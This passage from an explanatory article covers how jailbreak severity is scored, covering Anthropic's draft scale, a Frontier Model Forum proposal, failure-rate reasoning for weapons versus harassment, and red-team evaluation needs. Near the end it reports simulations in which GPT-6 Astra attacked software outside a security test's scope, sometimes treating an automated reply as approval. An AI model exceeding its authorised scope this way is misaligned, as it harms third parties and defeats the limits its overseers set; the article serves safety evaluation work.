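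The industry also had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the evidence didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. Anthropic later published a draft scale that scores a jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Developers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it.

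A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious, but it would get level 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own version, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the proposal scores similar qualities from 0 to 3 and gives the most weight to capability gain. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.

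To give that score, developers need to know how well the model performs without safeguards. They also need to know what other tools can do, which is why Anthropic had to rerun Amazon's tasks on weaker models. A red team can estimate from experience how easy a jailbreak is to find and use, but it needs a capability evaluation to rank how dangerous the jailbreak is.

### Where severe risks are still different

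For a harm such as harassment, the average failure rate describes most of the problem. OpenAI estimated from past conversations that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy even without the other safeguards, so about one in 2,100 would not. Halving that failure rate would roughly halve the harm.

For requests about weapons, the pattern of failures matters more than the number. Suppose a model blocks 99.9% of a million dangerous requests. The 1,000 failures might be isolated answers to 1,000 different people, few of whom could do anything with them. Or they might all come from one person with a reliable jailbreak, who now has every step of a plan. The failure rate is the same, but only the second case is likely to lead to a catastrophe. Testers should therefore report how broadly and reliably each jailbreak works, as FAR.AI did.

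The time available to respond also depends on the threat. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5 relied on a biological attacker needing weeks or months, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to break into Zero Energy. A ban after two days might stop the biological attacker but come too late to stop the hacker. Monitors would still have plenty of material to examine, since the median Zero Energy run used about 73 million tokens.

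Attackers can also switch models, so a developer that blocks help with weapons has achieved less if another model is equally capable and costs $58 to jailbreak. Switching matters less to a bank, which solves most of its own problem by fixing its chatbot, even if other banks' chatbots remain vulnerable.

Some safeguards have to work even when no user is attacking them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which the UK institute switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers and gave the model a security test to carry out. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often asked permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. A search for jailbreaks wouldn't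 have found this behaviour, because it occurred without anyone trying to make the model misbehave.

The institute says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary. Product teams that test agents for prohibited actions can build on those tests, but they would have to run much longer tasks and make the simulation convincing.

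Specialists still have to judge the answers that get past the safeguards. Somebody had to recognise which three of the 46 reports on GPT-5 contained practically useful information about biological weapons. If that person had mistaken a useful protocol for a useless one, OpenAI might have given the most dangerous jailbreak the lowest priority for repair.
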